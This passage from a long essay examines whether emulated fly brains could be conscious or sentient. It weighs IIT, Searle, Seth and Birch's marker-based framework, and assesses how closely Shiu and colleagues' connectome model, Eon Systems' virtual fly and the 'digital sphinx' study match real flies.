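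The figures of 391.25 and 6 follow from IIT but don't test whether it is true, because nobody has an independent way to find out whether PQRS feels anything.

### Simple circuits with enormous scores

In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected on his blog that very simple arrangements can have a very large Φ. A big enough two-dimensional grid of identical logic gates would have a larger Φ than a human brain, although it does nothing that anyone would call intelligent. He took this as a good reason to reject the theory.

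Small examples already suggest this. *From cacophony to hierarchy* reproduces two networks of six units each. One has a Φ of 0.48 ibits, and the other, which has much more feedback, has 11,452. Mayeux (2026), in *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates*, proves a much stronger result for the current version of the theory. He arranges units in a ring, where each unit turns on if an odd number of units among itself and its next two neighbours are on. The ring is always a complex if it has at least eight units and their number is not a multiple of three, so no smaller part of it can displace it. When every unit is on, a ring of twenty has a Φ above 2.6 × 10⁷, and a ring of forty has at least 1.8 × 10⁴⁶.

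In that state every unit is on, and because three is an odd number, every unit stays on. The forty components would have more than 10⁴³ times the Φ of PQRS even though they never change, so on this theory activity counts for nothing.

Tononi replied to Aaronson on the same blog. He accepted that a large grid would be conscious and argued that our sense that it couldn't be is not evidence against it. He suggested that Aaronson "stare at a blank wall and reconsider". A blank wall, he argued, gives us a rich experience of extended space while we do almost nothing, and some of the brain areas behind that experience are arranged like grids.

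This reply is consistent, and intuitions about odd systems are poor guides (functionalists need the same defence for Block's population of China). But it limits what IIT can tell us about emulations, because the conclusions that the ring is conscious and that the computer isn't both come from applying one formula far outside the human cases that support it. Anyone who discounts the first conclusion for that reason should also discount the second.

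In September 2023 more than a hundred researchers signed an open letter that called IIT pseudoscience. Their main complaint was that the experiments then in the news had not tested the theory's core claims. Tononi and Koch had already replied to similar complaints that scientists routinely test a theory where they can and then extrapolate. Physicists, for example, derived black holes from general relativity before anyone had observed one. Tononi and Koch also make predictions about people, such as that if doctors gradually weakened the fibres joining the two halves of a brain, one experience should split abruptly into two at a definite point. "Pseudoscience" seems too strong for a theory that makes such predictions, but confirming one in human brains would support the theory's claims about humans much more than its claims about transistors.

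### Searle's causal powers

Searle reached the same verdict on computers without using any measure. *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) describes a man who knows no Chinese, in a room with a rulebook for manipulating Chinese symbols. By following the rules, he returns the answers a Chinese speaker would give, but he understands none of it. Searle concludes that running a program can't be enough for understanding, because the man does everything the program does.

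Searle then considers a program that copies the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. The man carries it out by opening and closing valves in a huge system of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. Searle thinks it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. In his view, the pipes reproduce the pattern of firing but not the brain's "causal powers", by which he means its capacity to produce mental states. Functionalists usually answer that the man is only one part of the system and that the whole system understands. Chalmers reaches the opposite conclusion from Searle about an almost identical case, in which a single person works with written records for every neuron. Neither version is likely to persuade someone who starts with the opposing view.

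Searle held that consciousness is a biological feature of the brain, just as digestion is of the stomach. A simulation of the stomach's chemistry doesn't digest anything, because digestion takes real acids and enzymes. He allowed that other materials might have the powers needed for consciousness, and left it to neuroscience to find out what those powers are.

### Seth on what neurons do and what they are

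In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, a 2025 target article in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth tries to fill this gap. He claims that only living systems are conscious, though not necessarily all of them. On his view, life need not be carbon-based, and he thinks artificial consciousness becomes more plausible as machines become more like brains or living things. He argues that people assume functionalism too readily, and that the distinction it requires between a process and the material that carries it out is hard to draw in brains. He does not claim to have disproved functionalism.

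In a computer, the line between a program and the hardware that runs it is sharp because engineers made it so. A program fixes only the order of its steps, so one could pause a model of a fly's brain for a week between two time steps and get the same spikes afterwards. The line is less clear in neurons. Nitric oxide, which neurons use for signalling, passes straight through cell membranes, so an artificial neuron would have to detect it at an unmanageable number of places. Some spikes also apparently help protect the neuron that fires them from a build-up of damaging chemicals, so the same event both sends a signal and maintains the cell.

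Seth uses such cases against the gradual-replacement argument. If no chip could do exactly what the neuron it replaced did, a person with half their neurons replaced would begin to behave differently, and there would be no puzzle about how experience could fade while behaviour stayed the same. Chalmers could answer that his argument needs such chips only in principle, but Seth distrusts conclusions about the actual world that rest on imagining things that could never be built.

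A system's physical material can matter even when it is a silicon chip. Seth describes experiments in which Adrian Thompson used artificial evolution to configure reprogrammable chips. Some of the resulting circuits depended on where their components were relative to the power supply, and others worked only at a particular room temperature. Thompson tried to fix the temperature problem by evolving circuits in fridges set to different temperatures. Natural evolution had longer to build such dependencies into brains.

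These are mostly reasons to think that emulation is difficult, though. A modeller who learns about nitric oxide can add its concentration to the model, as well as a hunger signal. Seth would then need an argument against a simulation that left nothing out.

Seth's argument concerns how living things stay alive. He holds that the brain perceives by predicting the causes of its sensory signals and correcting its errors. Some of these predictions concern the body's own condition, such as its heart rate or blood chemistry, and serve mainly to keep the body within the limits it can survive, rather than to find out facts. In his account, emotions feel good or bad because they are part of this control. The same self-maintenance goes on at every level down to the single cell, which, unlike a computer, constantly rebuilds its own parts and boundary.

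Seth says that living systems have "skin in the game", and cites *The feasibility of artificial consciousness through the lens of neuroscience*, a 2023 paper by the neuroscientists Jaan Aru, Matthew Larkum and James Shine. They argue that an organism's survival depends on linked processes within its cells, between its cells and across its whole body, and that today's artificial systems have no parallel to this. A simulation can include a variable for energy and a rule that stops the program when the variable reaches zero, but the machine is in no danger when that happens.

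This plausibly explains why human feelings have the character they do, but it is a much weaker argument that nothing could have feelings without a metabolism. *From cacophony to hierarchy* raises the worry that self-maintenance may only be how consciousness happened to evolve. In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, a commentary on Seth's article, Kleiner adds that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living systems.

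Current evidence gives little basis for deciding whether consciousness depends on being alive or on functional organisation. Every creature we confidently call conscious is alive and has a brain with a rich functional organisation, so we have no clear case of consciousness with only one of the two. McClelland (2024), in *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness*, argues that the biological and functional camps both overestimate what the evidence shows, and recommends agnosticism.

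Block has looked for a case that might help. *From cacophony to hierarchy* describes his suggestion that consciousness may need the electrochemical machinery of real neurons, in which signals cross from cell to cell as released chemicals. Comb jellies, possibly the first animals, have a nervous system that at one stage of life is almost entirely electrical, and they are not strong candidates for consciousness. The animals that are strong candidates all have electrochemical nervous systems. This is suggestive, but it is a single comparison between lineages that differ in countless other ways. (It would favour living flies over their emulations.)

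### The storm and the calculator

Biological naturalists often say that a simulated brain would not be conscious, just as a computer that simulates a storm doesn't get wet. Functionalists reply with Chalmers's point that simulating some things reproduces them. A simulated calculator really does add numbers, and *contra anil seth on ai consciousness*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, points out that you can play games on a simulated Atari console.

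*From cacophony to hierarchy* explains why neither the storm nor the calculator settles whether a simulated brain would be conscious. A simulation keeps a thing's abstract pattern but not its material. Simulating a storm or a curry doesn't produce a real one, because these depend on their material, while simulating a sum or digital money does, because these depend only on their pattern. Both examples are therefore correct, but using either as proof assumes an answer to the question in dispute, which is whether consciousness depends on its material or only on its pattern.

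Seth largely agrees. He says that a simulation would be guaranteed to produce consciousness only if computation is sufficient for it, and that the storm comparison is just a reminder that this sufficiency needs an argument. He also considers the retort that a simulated storm would feel wet to a simulated person standing in it. That would be true only if the simulated person felt anything, which is the question in dispute.

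Friston's phrase "a category error" has the same weakness. Expecting water from a weather model is an error because we already know that rain is water. We don't have that kind of knowledge about experience, so the objection holds only if some further theory, such as Seth's or Tononi's, shows that simulating experience, like simulating rain, doesn't produce it.

Thought in the thin sense is easier to attribute to an emulation. The synaptic weights that training changed in Minnick and colleagues' damped network functioned as a memory, and it would be odd to call them a mere simulation of one. Seth accepts something similar about intelligence, which he defines by what a system can do. He says computers do play chess, or a version of it. *Intrinsic meaning, perception, and matching* (2024), which applies IIT to perception, accepts that computers may soon behave just as we do but denies that anything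 would mean anything to them. On that view, the damped network's weights represent the odour only to the people who study the network.

### Evidence other than activity

IIT's proponents give no weight to the spikes in an emulation's log, so they would want to examine the hardware. It would help them to know how many components each component influences, whether that influence returns to where it began, and how disturbing one part affects the rest of the machine. Tononi and Koch concede that nobody can calculate Φ exactly for a realistic system, and even the 117-unit computer has about 1.7 × 10³⁵ possible states. Investigators would therefore have to argue from a machine's general layout. Support for the theory itself would keep coming from human studies, such as those using the perturbational complexity index (PCI), a score for how the brain responds to a magnetic pulse.

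Evidence of this sort could change a reasonable person's estimate without any change in activity. Take the person from earlier who gave living flies a 30% chance of being conscious and arrived at about 16% for a well-matched emulation. Suppose she also gives IIT a 20% chance of being right. She then learns that the emulation has moved, with every spike unchanged, from a laptop to purpose-built hardware that has a 90% chance of sharing the fly's causal structure. Her estimate rises by 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.9, or 5.4 percentage points, to nearly 22%.

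A biological naturalist would ask whether the system keeps itself going by taking in energy and repairing and replacing its own parts, and whether it would fall apart if it stopped. Unlike a living fly, the current emulations do none of this. Simulating hunger wouldn't help, because nothing would starve. A synthetic organism might pass this test, but that would be only modest evidence of consciousness, because Seth allows that some living things may feel nothing.

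Experiments could also weaken Seth's claim that what neurons do is inseparable from what they are. He describes methods for measuring whether a system's large-scale behaviour is closed, meaning that knowing or changing its finer details adds nothing to what one can predict or control at the larger scale. Computers are designed to be closed in this sense. If a fly's brain proved to be closed at the level of spikes and voltages, his claim would be much harder to maintain. His argument from self-maintenance would be unaffected, because a brain could be perfectly predictable from its spikes and still have to keep itself alive.

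## The view that markers should decide while theories disagree

Doctors who treat unresponsive patients, and governments that write animal welfare laws, can't wait for functionalists and their opponents to agree. They rely on markers, observable features whose presence raises or lowers the probability that a patient or an animal is conscious. Some philosophers and scientists would treat emulations the same way. *The Case for Insect Consciousness*, published in Asterisk, argues that we could dismiss the signs that insects feel pain if we had a generally accepted theory that ruled out insect consciousness, but we have no such theory, so we have to give the signs some weight.

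### How researchers validate a marker

Validation starts with healthy adults, because they can tell us what they experience. Researchers compare people who are awake with people under anaesthetic, or moments when volunteers report seeing a faint picture with moments when they don't, and look for a feature that goes with the experience. They then look for that feature in people who can't report anything. In 2006 the neuroscientist Adrian Owen and his colleagues asked healthy volunteers in a brain scanner to imagine playing tennis, and an area involved in planning movement became active. When they gave the same instruction to a woman whom doctors had diagnosed as being in a vegetative state, the same area responded. (Researchers calibrated the perturbational complexity index on people who could report, too.)

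This step assumes that the activity means the same thing in a damaged brain as in a healthy one. Patients who recover can sometimes confirm they were conscious. In *The Edge of Sentience*, Birch (2024) describes Kate Bainbridge, who was unresponsive for about five months after her brain became inflamed. Her doctors presumed she was unconscious. Once she could use a keyboard, she told them about the fear and pain she had felt while they suctioned her airway.

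Researchers can't check a marker in animals against the subject's later report, as they can in humans. An insect such as a fly also has no cortex, so researchers have to restate any marker that refers to part of the cortex in more general terms, and each restatement is a guess about which aspect of the original mattered. An emulation also lacks living cells and an evolutionary history, and biological naturalists think living cells matter most.

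The inference from a marker to consciousness weakens quickly outside humans, as some invented figures show. Suppose a marker appears in 90% of conscious adults and 5% of unconscious ones, which makes it 18 times as likely in a conscious adult. If there is a 50% chance that the marker works the same way in flies, and it otherwise appears in half of them whether or not they are conscious, then it is only about 2.5 times as likely in a conscious fly as in an unconscious one. If the chance that it works the same way in an emulation is 20%, the ratio drops to about 1.4. *Tests for consciousness in humans and beyond* (Tim Bayne and colleagues, 2024) concludes that most existing tests are of limited use, and that many of the groups that most need a test have none.

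The usual remedy is to look for several markers together, as a doctor looks for a set of symptoms. This works less well in a copied brain because its features are rarely independent.

### When an emulation becomes a sentience candidate

Birch writes about sentience, which he defines as the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. This is narrower than consciousness, because a being could in principle see colours without liking or disliking anything. In *Précis of The Edge of Sentience*, Birch (2025) recommends asking whether a system is a sentience candidate, an investigation priority, or neither, instead of asking whether it is sentient.

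A system is a sentience candidate if the evidence implies a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and if that evidence is rich enough to help people identify risks to the system's welfare and design precautions. An investigation priority falls short of this standard, but further research could plausibly make it a candidate, and human activity affects it in ways that might call for precautions. Birch counts adult insects as candidates and roundworms as investigation priorities. The standard for candidacy is fairly low, so someone could accept that flies meet it while thinking they probably feel nothing.

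Birch thinks that a complete neuron-by-neuron emulation of an insect, fish or mouse, moving around a virtual or real environment, is a candidate if it shows the same profile of behaviour that made the original animal a candidate. Because the emulation must show this behaviour itself, the test is stricter than Sandberg's principle of analogy, which protects an emulation because of what its builders set out to copy. A fly model whose neurons fire but which produces no behaviour would not qualify. Nor would a perfect emulation of the roundworm *C. elegans*, since the worm itself isn't a candidate.

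Birch concedes that sentience might depend on processes too fine to affect behaviour, in which case the emulation could behave perfectly and feel nothing, but he thinks we should not risk assuming so. He told IEEE Spectrum that an emulated mouse brain might achieve a form of sentience by re-creating all the same computations, which is a functionalist argument. So his approach relies partly on theory, since it needs functionalism to be a realistic possibility, though not necessarily true.

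### The evidence that flies feel pain

To apply Birch's test to a fly emulation, we need to know which evidence made living flies candidates for sentience. Much of it comes from a framework of eight criteria. The Biologist's *Six-legged suffering* reports that Birch's team developed them after the UK government asked him in 2020 to lead a study of which animals it should consider sentient. The team's work led to the inclusion of octopuses, crabs and lobsters in the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022.

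*Can insects feel pain* (Gibbons, Crump and colleagues, 2022) then applied the criteria to six orders of insects. Adult flies and mosquitoes met six of the eight, as did adult cockroaches and termites. The framework counts that as strong evidence of pain. Adults of the other orders, except beetles, met three or four, which counts as substantial evidence.

A connectome model of a fly does much worse on most of the criteria:

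| Criterion | Connectome model with simple neurons |
|---|---|
| 1. Receptors that respond to harmful stimuli | At most, copies of such cells, which an experimenter switches on |
| 2. Brain regions that combine information from several senses | Copied with the wiring |
| 3. Pathways from those receptors to those regions | Copied with the wiring, where the map covers them |
| 4. Painkillers, or the body's own chemicals, change the response to harm | No variables for them |
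| 5. The animal trades off avoiding harm against getting something it wants | No hunger or other needs to trade off |
| 6. Flexible self-protection, such as tending a wound | No wounds |
| 7. Learning to associate harm with other things | Only if a modeller adds a learning rule |
| 8. The animal seeks out painkillers when injured | Nothing to seek |

Living flies make trade-offs of the kind in the fifth row. A hungry fly is less likely than a fed one to jump away from extreme heat. A decapitated fly can still jump, but hunger no longer makes a difference, so the brain must be involved. A model with no hunger signal can't reproduce this trade-off. Current fly models are therefore not sentience candidates by Birch's standard, although they could be investigation priorities.

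Gibbons and colleagues found no good evidence that any insect failed a criterion, but for many combinations of insect and criterion there was little research. Barrett, Chittka and colleagues' *Short research summary* (2022) presents the review's results, and in replies to its readers Meghan Barrett says there was no real data on the eighth criterion in particular. She also explains that the framework treats pain as unknown in a group that researchers have not tested properly, and as unlikely in a group where good research shows that the features are absent. *C. elegans*, for example, fails the second criterion, because its complete wiring map is evidence that the feature is absent.

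But the same worm also makes trade-offs between avoiding harm and getting what it wants, and Barrett lists such trade-offs among the most important criteria. Either 302 neurons are enough for some sort of feeling, or trade-offs are easier to produce without feeling than the framework assumes. I suspect many readers would choose the second explanation, and anyone who does should also give less weight to trade-offs as a marker in flies.

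### Looking for particular circuits

In *The conductor model of consciousness*, Benitez, Pennartz and Senn (2024) propose a test that depends much more on what is inside the system. They start from the fact that a brain can produce sensory activity by itself, as it does in dreams and imagination, and has to learn to distinguish this from activity that the world causes. They postulate a network, the conductor, that teaches the rest of the brain which is which, and they suggest that awareness arises from this labelling. Their extended Turing test keeps Turing's original requirement about behaviour and adds three about circuits. Here is how a connectome model of a fly would do:

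- **Behaviour like a conscious agent's.** A fly can't hold a conversation, so a fair version would compare the model with a living fly. Minnick and colleagues' simulated fly finds odours, but a hand-written rule does part of the steering.
- **An encoding network and a generative network (eTT-1).** The encoder turns sensory input into an abstract representation, and the generator recreates sensory activity from that representation. The path from the smell receptors to the Kenyon cells might pass as a crude encoder. The runaway loop is no generator, because it doesn't recreate the activity of any particular odour.
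- **A discriminator and a conductor (eTT-2).** The discriminator judges whether sensory activity came from inside or outside, and the conductor directs its learning and that of the other two networks. Nobody has identified either in a fly model. To look for a discriminator, researchers could produce the same activity in the smell relay with and without the receptors, and check whether any cell elsewhere responds to the difference.
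- **A global affective component (eTT-3).** This represents the agent's needs, and signals such as a threat to its existence can override everything else. The models have no needs. The punishment signal in Minnick and colleagues' learning experiment does change synapses, but the experimenters decide when it arrives.

A connectome model fails eTT-2, but Benitez and colleagues say that failure would indicate only the absence of human-like consciousness, and that a system could also pass without being conscious. A living fly might well fail too. The test also loses much of the appeal of using markers, because its three circuit criteria come from one particular theory of consciousness, and someone who doubts that theory has little reason to care whether a machine meets them.

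### The objection that emulations are built to match

Simply counting markers in the table of pain criteria creates a problem. A model meets the first three more or less automatically, because they describe wiring that its builders copied. Meeting three criteria would count as substantial evidence of pain in an insect, so applying the framework mechanically would mean finding substantial evidence of pain in a connectome that was stored on a disk and had never been run.

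Markers are informative about living animals because nobody built the animals to show them. If a crab guards its injured leg, one good explanation is that the leg hurts. Birch contrasts this with robotic patients at Imperial College London, which engineers programmed to grimace under pressure so that medical students could learn how hard to press. The programming fully explains the grimace, so the grimace is no evidence of pain. He calls this the gaming problem, and thinks it is worst for language models, which learn from vast amounts of human writing about feelings. He adds that a system that shows every marker on an imperfect list may deserve more suspicion than one that misses a few.

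An emulation's builders likewise adjust it where it differs from the animal. If they adjust a fly model until it keeps weight off an injured leg, it will do so whether or not it feels anything.

Birch thinks the gaming problem does not arise at all for neuron-by-neuron emulations, and that we should take their markers at face value. He has a point, since a fly emulation has no text about pain to draw on and no goal of persuading anyone. But the robotic patients have no information about our criteria either, and their designers' choices are enough to make their markers unreliable. Birch's own statement of the problem covers designers as well as systems.

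Evolution also "fitted" animals to protect their injuries, and it could presumably have produced this behaviour without feeling. One might therefore object that a living fly's behaviour is no better evidence of feeling than behaviour an engineer has fitted. But evolution did not select animals for matching a list of signs taken from another creature, and in humans, at least, the mechanism that evolved involves pain. An engineer who already knows what the behaviour should look like can produce it by a shortcut, as the makers of the robotic patients did.

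Birch's exemption seems right for an emulation whose every parameter came from measuring the nervous system, because nobody would have set any of them by looking at behaviour. The OpenWorm project, which aims to emulate *C. elegans*, came somewhat close in 2014 when it put an early model in a Lego robot. Nobody programmed any particular behaviour, but the robot stopped moving forward when something stimulated its "nose", roughly as a worm would. The fly models rely on more tuning. Mitelut's proposed emulators are at the other extreme, because they would learn from recordings of the same behaviour that observers would later treat as a marker.

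### Sorting fitted features from unfitted ones

A feature can still be evidence if nobody fitted the emulation to produce it. Birch relies on this idea when he imagines insect-like virtual agents that evolve over thousands of generations and begin to tend their wounds, without ever having interacted with an insect. He would treat them as sentience candidates because they would not be mimicking anything. He would also take it seriously if a language model turned out to have learned an architecture associated with consciousness that its designers had not built in.

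When an emulation shows a feature that its builders didn't fit, this is mainly evidence that the copy is good. The person in the earlier example, who gave functionalism a 60% chance of being true and living flies a 30% chance of being conscious, might give a new fly model a 20% chance of matching a fly's brain well enough. The probability that it is conscious by this route is then 3.6%. Its builders gave it a hunger signal to improve its feeding, and they later discover that it is also slower to flee from heat when hungry, as real flies are, though none of them had thought about heat. If 80% of matching models would do this and 10% of the others would, her confidence in the match rises to 67% and the probability of consciousness to 12%. More such features could not raise that probability above 18%, which is what she would give if she were certain of the match.

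If the builders had kept tuning the model until hunger affected its response to heat, the effect would have appeared in good and bad copies alike, and her estimate should have stayed at 3.6%. This suggests that a feature should be treated as fitted, and given no weight, if the builders would have changed the model had the feature been missing.

The rule applies to tuned constants, added components, discarded versions, and selection by an audience. If a hundred people post videos of virtual flies and only the most lifelike one spreads, that fly's lifelike behaviour is partly a result of the selection.

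| Feature | Would the builders have kept the model without it? | Weight as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sugar makes the feeding motor neuron fire (Shiu and colleagues) | No, they tuned their one constant to get this | None |
| The simulated fly turns towards the stronger odour (Minnick and colleagues) | No, they wrote a rule for it | None |
| The damped network goes quiet when the odour stops | Probably not, as the damping was there to correct the runaway firing | Little |
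| The damped network learns to avoid an odour only when punishment comes with it | Perhaps, since they added the learning rule but apparently didn't set the damping for this purpose | Some |
| The undamped network keeps firing after the odour stops | Yes, nobody was aiming for it | Counts against the match |

The runaway firing in the last row shows that being unfitted is not enough. It is evidence of a poor copy, because living flies do nothing like it. A feature that follows automatically from a fitted one should also get no separate credit. If a network with shuffled connections shows the same feature, the feature probably comes from the simple model neurons and is weak evidence about whether the fly's wiring has been copied well. But passing this shuffling check doesn't make up for a feature having been fitted. Shiu and colleagues' sugar response passes, but they had tuned their constant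 on the real wiring.

Outsiders can apply the rule only if they know what the builders adjusted. Birch tentatively suggests that a code of practice for this kind of research should require teams to immediately publish any behaviour that would count as a marker of sentience in an animal. Such a report would be much more useful with a list of everything the team had adjusted, written before anyone looked for the behaviour.

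## How far the emulated flies and larger brain models match real brains

Shiu and colleagues come fairly close to that standard. They report fitting only one constant in a model with roughly 50 million synapses, and they checked their predictions against living flies. Their model is therefore the best place to start in judging how faithful current copies are. Functionalists and people who rely on markers need to know how faithful the copies are, as would a proponent of IIT before concluding that purpose-built hardware has a fly's causal structure.

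### What the 2024 fly model got right

When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the proboscis's largest segment. Shiu and colleagues tuned their model's constant on this response, so they learned more from a screen of 106 cell types in the brain's feeding region. In the model, they made each type fire at 50 spikes a second and checked whether MN9 fired. In living flies, they genetically engineered the same cells to respond to red light, switched on the light and watched whether the segment lifted.

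| | Segment lifted in living flies | Segment stayed down |
|---|---|---|
| MN9 fired in the model | 10 cell types | 1 |
| MN9 stayed silent in the model | 4 | 91 |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 cell types, or 95%. Only 14 of them lifted the segment in living flies, so answering "no" every time would have scored 87% but found none of the 14. The model found ten, with one false positive, which is impressive for a model made of identical neurons.

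In the model, a group of taste neurons that carry a receptor called Ir94e made MN9 fire less, although earlier work had suggested that these neurons help attract flies to weakly salty food. Shiu and colleagues then switched them on in living flies, which extended the proboscis less often to weak sugar but still responded to strong sugar, as the model had predicted. Nobody had tuned the model to produce this result, so it is good evidence that this part of the copy is accurate.

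Antennal grooming uses different neurons, so it gave the team an independent check on the model. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae connect directly to the same cell, one with 103 synapses and the other with 78. In the model, only the first group strongly excited the cell, though the wiring map might suggest that both would. Recordings from living flies showed the same difference. Three inhibitory cells seem to cancel out the second group's effect. Silencing them in the model allowed the second group to excite the cell, but the team had not yet tried this in a fly.

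The model's failures mostly come from what it leaves out. Activating a cell type called Phantom makes living flies extend the proboscis, possibly because Phantom inhibits another cell that suppresses feeding. In the model, that other cell is already silent, so inhibiting it has no effect. Flies also need a cell type called Usnea to respond normally to sugar, but Usnea plays no role in the model's response. Blocking a gene that Usnea needs to process neuropeptides, a class of slow chemical signals, impaired feeding in much the same way as silencing Usnea. Usnea therefore probably works through neuropeptides, which the model does not include.

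The model's results depend considerably on treating glutamate as inhibitory, though it can also be excitatory in flies. When Shiu and colleagues made it excitatory throughout the brain, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding, and the false alarm rate in the screen rose from 1% to 16%. Changing the fitted constant mattered much less. The model was 88% accurate across all the team's tests with the constant raised by 30%, and 85% accurate with it lowered by 30%.

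### Where the 91% and 95% figures come from

Shiu and colleagues tested 164 predictions in all, and 91% were consistent with what they found in flies. Excluding the screen, where "no" was nearly always the right answer, 84% of the predictions were consistent, or about 49 of 58. Most of the 164 predictions concerned whether a cell responds at all, or whether silencing it weakens a response. They warn that the model's absolute firing rates are unlikely to be accurate.

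Publicity for Eon Systems' embodied fly gave a higher figure of 95%. Eon's co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross said in an announcement, reposted by Human Progress, that the 2024 model "predicted motor behavior at 95% accuracy". Gizmodo attributed a different claim to Eon, that an algorithm could match the firing of virtual neurons to that of neurons in a real fly brain with 95% accuracy. Shiu and colleagues report no overall accuracy of 95%. The figure most likely comes from the screen's result of 101 out of 106. If so, the announcement overstated a result about one segment of the proboscis by applying it to motor behaviour in general, and Gizmodo's version is wrong because the screen did not compare the firing of virtual and real neurons.

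Even the 91% applies to only a small part of the brain. The sugar, water, bitter and Ir94e pathways together involved 613 neurons, about half a percent of the model. The tests covered only these pathways and the grooming circuit, so they are weak evidence about whether the model's sense of direction, memory or sleep would resemble a fly's. However, Shiu and colleagues mention that another group's similar model accurately reproduced the activity of the ring of neurons that serves as a fly's compass.

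### A brain that starts silent

The model's equations keep it silent without input. A resting neuron has v = v₀ and g = 0, which makes dv/dt and dg/dt both zero. Because the model has no background noise, neither v nor g ever changes.

The model can't produce any rhythm spontaneously, including the slow waves of deep sleep. If someone shows a rhythm in it, they must have supplied an input or changed the equations, and the rhythm may have come from the input. Activity could in principle sustain itself once started, as it did in the runaway smell relay, but a brief input would still have to start it.

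*A Single-Cell Level and Connectome-Derived Computational Model of the Drosophila Brain* describes an earlier fly model with 20,089 neurons and about a million synapses. Its makers simulated the brain at rest and compared it with a version whose connections they had shuffled. A resting simulation like this is a better place to look for spontaneous rhythms, although an observer would need to know what keeps its neurons firing.

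### What moved Eon's fly

Eon Systems' video of March 2026 shows a virtual fly walking towards food, stopping to groom itself and then eating. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported the company's claim to have connected a complete brain emulation to a virtual body, and contrasted this with projects that relied on machine learning instead of brain data. Eon's later *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) makes much more modest claims.

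The brain is mainly Shiu and colleagues' model. Every 15 milliseconds, the system turns events in the virtual world into activity in sensory neurons and calculates how the brain model responds. It then reads a few descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain towards the body, and passes the commands to controllers that move NeuroMechFly, a published body model. The movement changes what the fly senses in the next cycle.

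| What the viewer sees | What the connectome model contributes | What comes from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Walking | Activity in a neuron linked to forward speed | All the leg movements, from a controller trained to imitate walking flies |
| Turning | Activity in two steering neurons | A hand-chosen rule for how far that activity turns the fly, and the leg movements |
| Grooming | The path from touch neurons in the antennae to descending neurons for grooming | "Virtual dust" that switches on the touch neurons, and a controller for the forelegs |
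| Eating | The path from sugar-sensing neurons to MN9 | Contact with virtual food, which switches on the sugar-sensing neurons |
| Flickering activity in the visual system | Very little effect on behaviour | A separate model of the fly's visual system |

A living fly has more than a thousand descending neurons, and circuits in its nerve cord turn their commands into coordinated steps. Eon's model reads only a handful of these neurons and has no nerve cord. Eon compares this to predicting what a car will do from the steering wheel, accelerator and brake, without simulating the engine. That is reasonable for predicting where the fly goes, but an observer can't tell from the fly's movements what kind of brain is producing them, just as they can't tell from a car's turn whether a person or an autopilot is steering.

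Eon may also have driven the walking more directly than the video suggests. In *You wouldn't SIMULATE a fruit fly?*, a hobbyist describes connecting an early release of Eon's brain code to NeuroMechFly. The virtual fly shuffled forwards, and he first thought it had chosen to approach sugar. He then noticed that the code seemed to be force-stimulating P9, a neuron whose activity makes flies walk. If Eon's demonstration did the same, its fly walked because an experimenter had switched on that neuron. Eon's account names a different neuron for forward speed and does not explain what activates that neuron.

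This is hard to settle because the company did not publish a scientific paper or the full code with the video. But it states most of the limitations itself. It calls the visual activity "decorative", says that it chose the mappings between brain and body by hand and somewhat arbitrarily, and warns against treating the emulated fly as proof that wiring alone can recover a fly's whole range of behaviour.

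Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that the body model hides the brain model's mistakes. The foundation, which itself works towards brain emulation, objects that a controller with a built-in gait will turn even a noisy or badly timed signal into a step, so a random number generator could appear to walk like a fly. It also suspects that the virtual world is so simple that there is only ever one thing to do. Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at the Janelia Research Campus, similarly suggests in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that any random network connected to NeuroMechFly in this way might produce a walking fly.

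Philip Shiu, who led the 2024 study and now heads engineering at Eon, partly agreed. He told The Transmitter that the system is "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

The critics are clearly right about the walking, but their case is weaker against the connectome's role in choosing between behaviours. The signal from virtual dust reaches the grooming neurons through the fly's own wiring, and a randomly wired brain might well have sent it somewhere else. But Shiu and colleagues had already tested that pathway without a body, so the good evidence for it is in the 2024 paper, and the video adds almost nothing. A short script that made the fly groom when dusty, eat when touching food and otherwise walk towards food would have produced much the same video.

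### A worm's wiring in a fly's body

Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, tested how much lifelike movement proves by connecting a simulated fly body to a model of a roundworm's nervous system. They built the model from the 302-neuron connectome of *C. elegans* and based the strength of each connection on its number of synapses. The simulated fly had 42 leg actuators and 148 sensors that measured the positions and movements of its legs and body.

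The connections between the worm network and the fly's body were deliberately unrealistic. A random mixing rule sent the body's signals to the worm's 82 sensory neurons, regardless of whether a neuron detects touch or smell in a real worm. An artificial neural network converted the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces on the fly's legs. Brunton and colleagues trained this output network by deep reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method, rewarding it for matching the recorded leg movements of real flies. They did not train the worm network.

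The result walked very much like a fly, with realistic joint angles and leg coordination. The activity of the simulated worm neurons rose and fell in time with the steps. Brunton and colleagues call the model scientifically meaningless, since worms have no legs and a fly uses more motor neurons for its legs than a worm has neurons. They think all the learning happened in the output network and the worm's connectome only supplied varied activity, which a randomly connected network could have supplied just as well.

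The journal eLife published the study with its reviews in August 2026. In its assessment, eLife called the work valuable and the evidence for the basic claim solid, but asked for more analysis and a better description of the methods. One reviewer noted that Brunton and colleagues had not tried a random or shuffled network in place of the worm's. Others noted that worms wriggle rhythmically, so the output network might have used a real rhythm in the worm's circuits. If so, the model is not quite meaningless, and behaviours that don't need a rhythm might be harder to fake.

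Brunton and colleagues offer another explanation, that signals from the stepping legs made the worm neurons cycle. Cutting those signals would help to distinguish the two explanations, because if the neurons kept cycling, they would be generating the rhythm themselves. Either way, the experiment shows that a body can walk like a fly without anything like a fly's brain.

Eon's fly differs from the sphinx in design. The Transmitter reports that Eon also used deep reinforcement learning to join the parts, while Eon describes hand-chosen mappings and controllers trained by imitation. In both flies, though, the ability to walk came from training outside the connectome.

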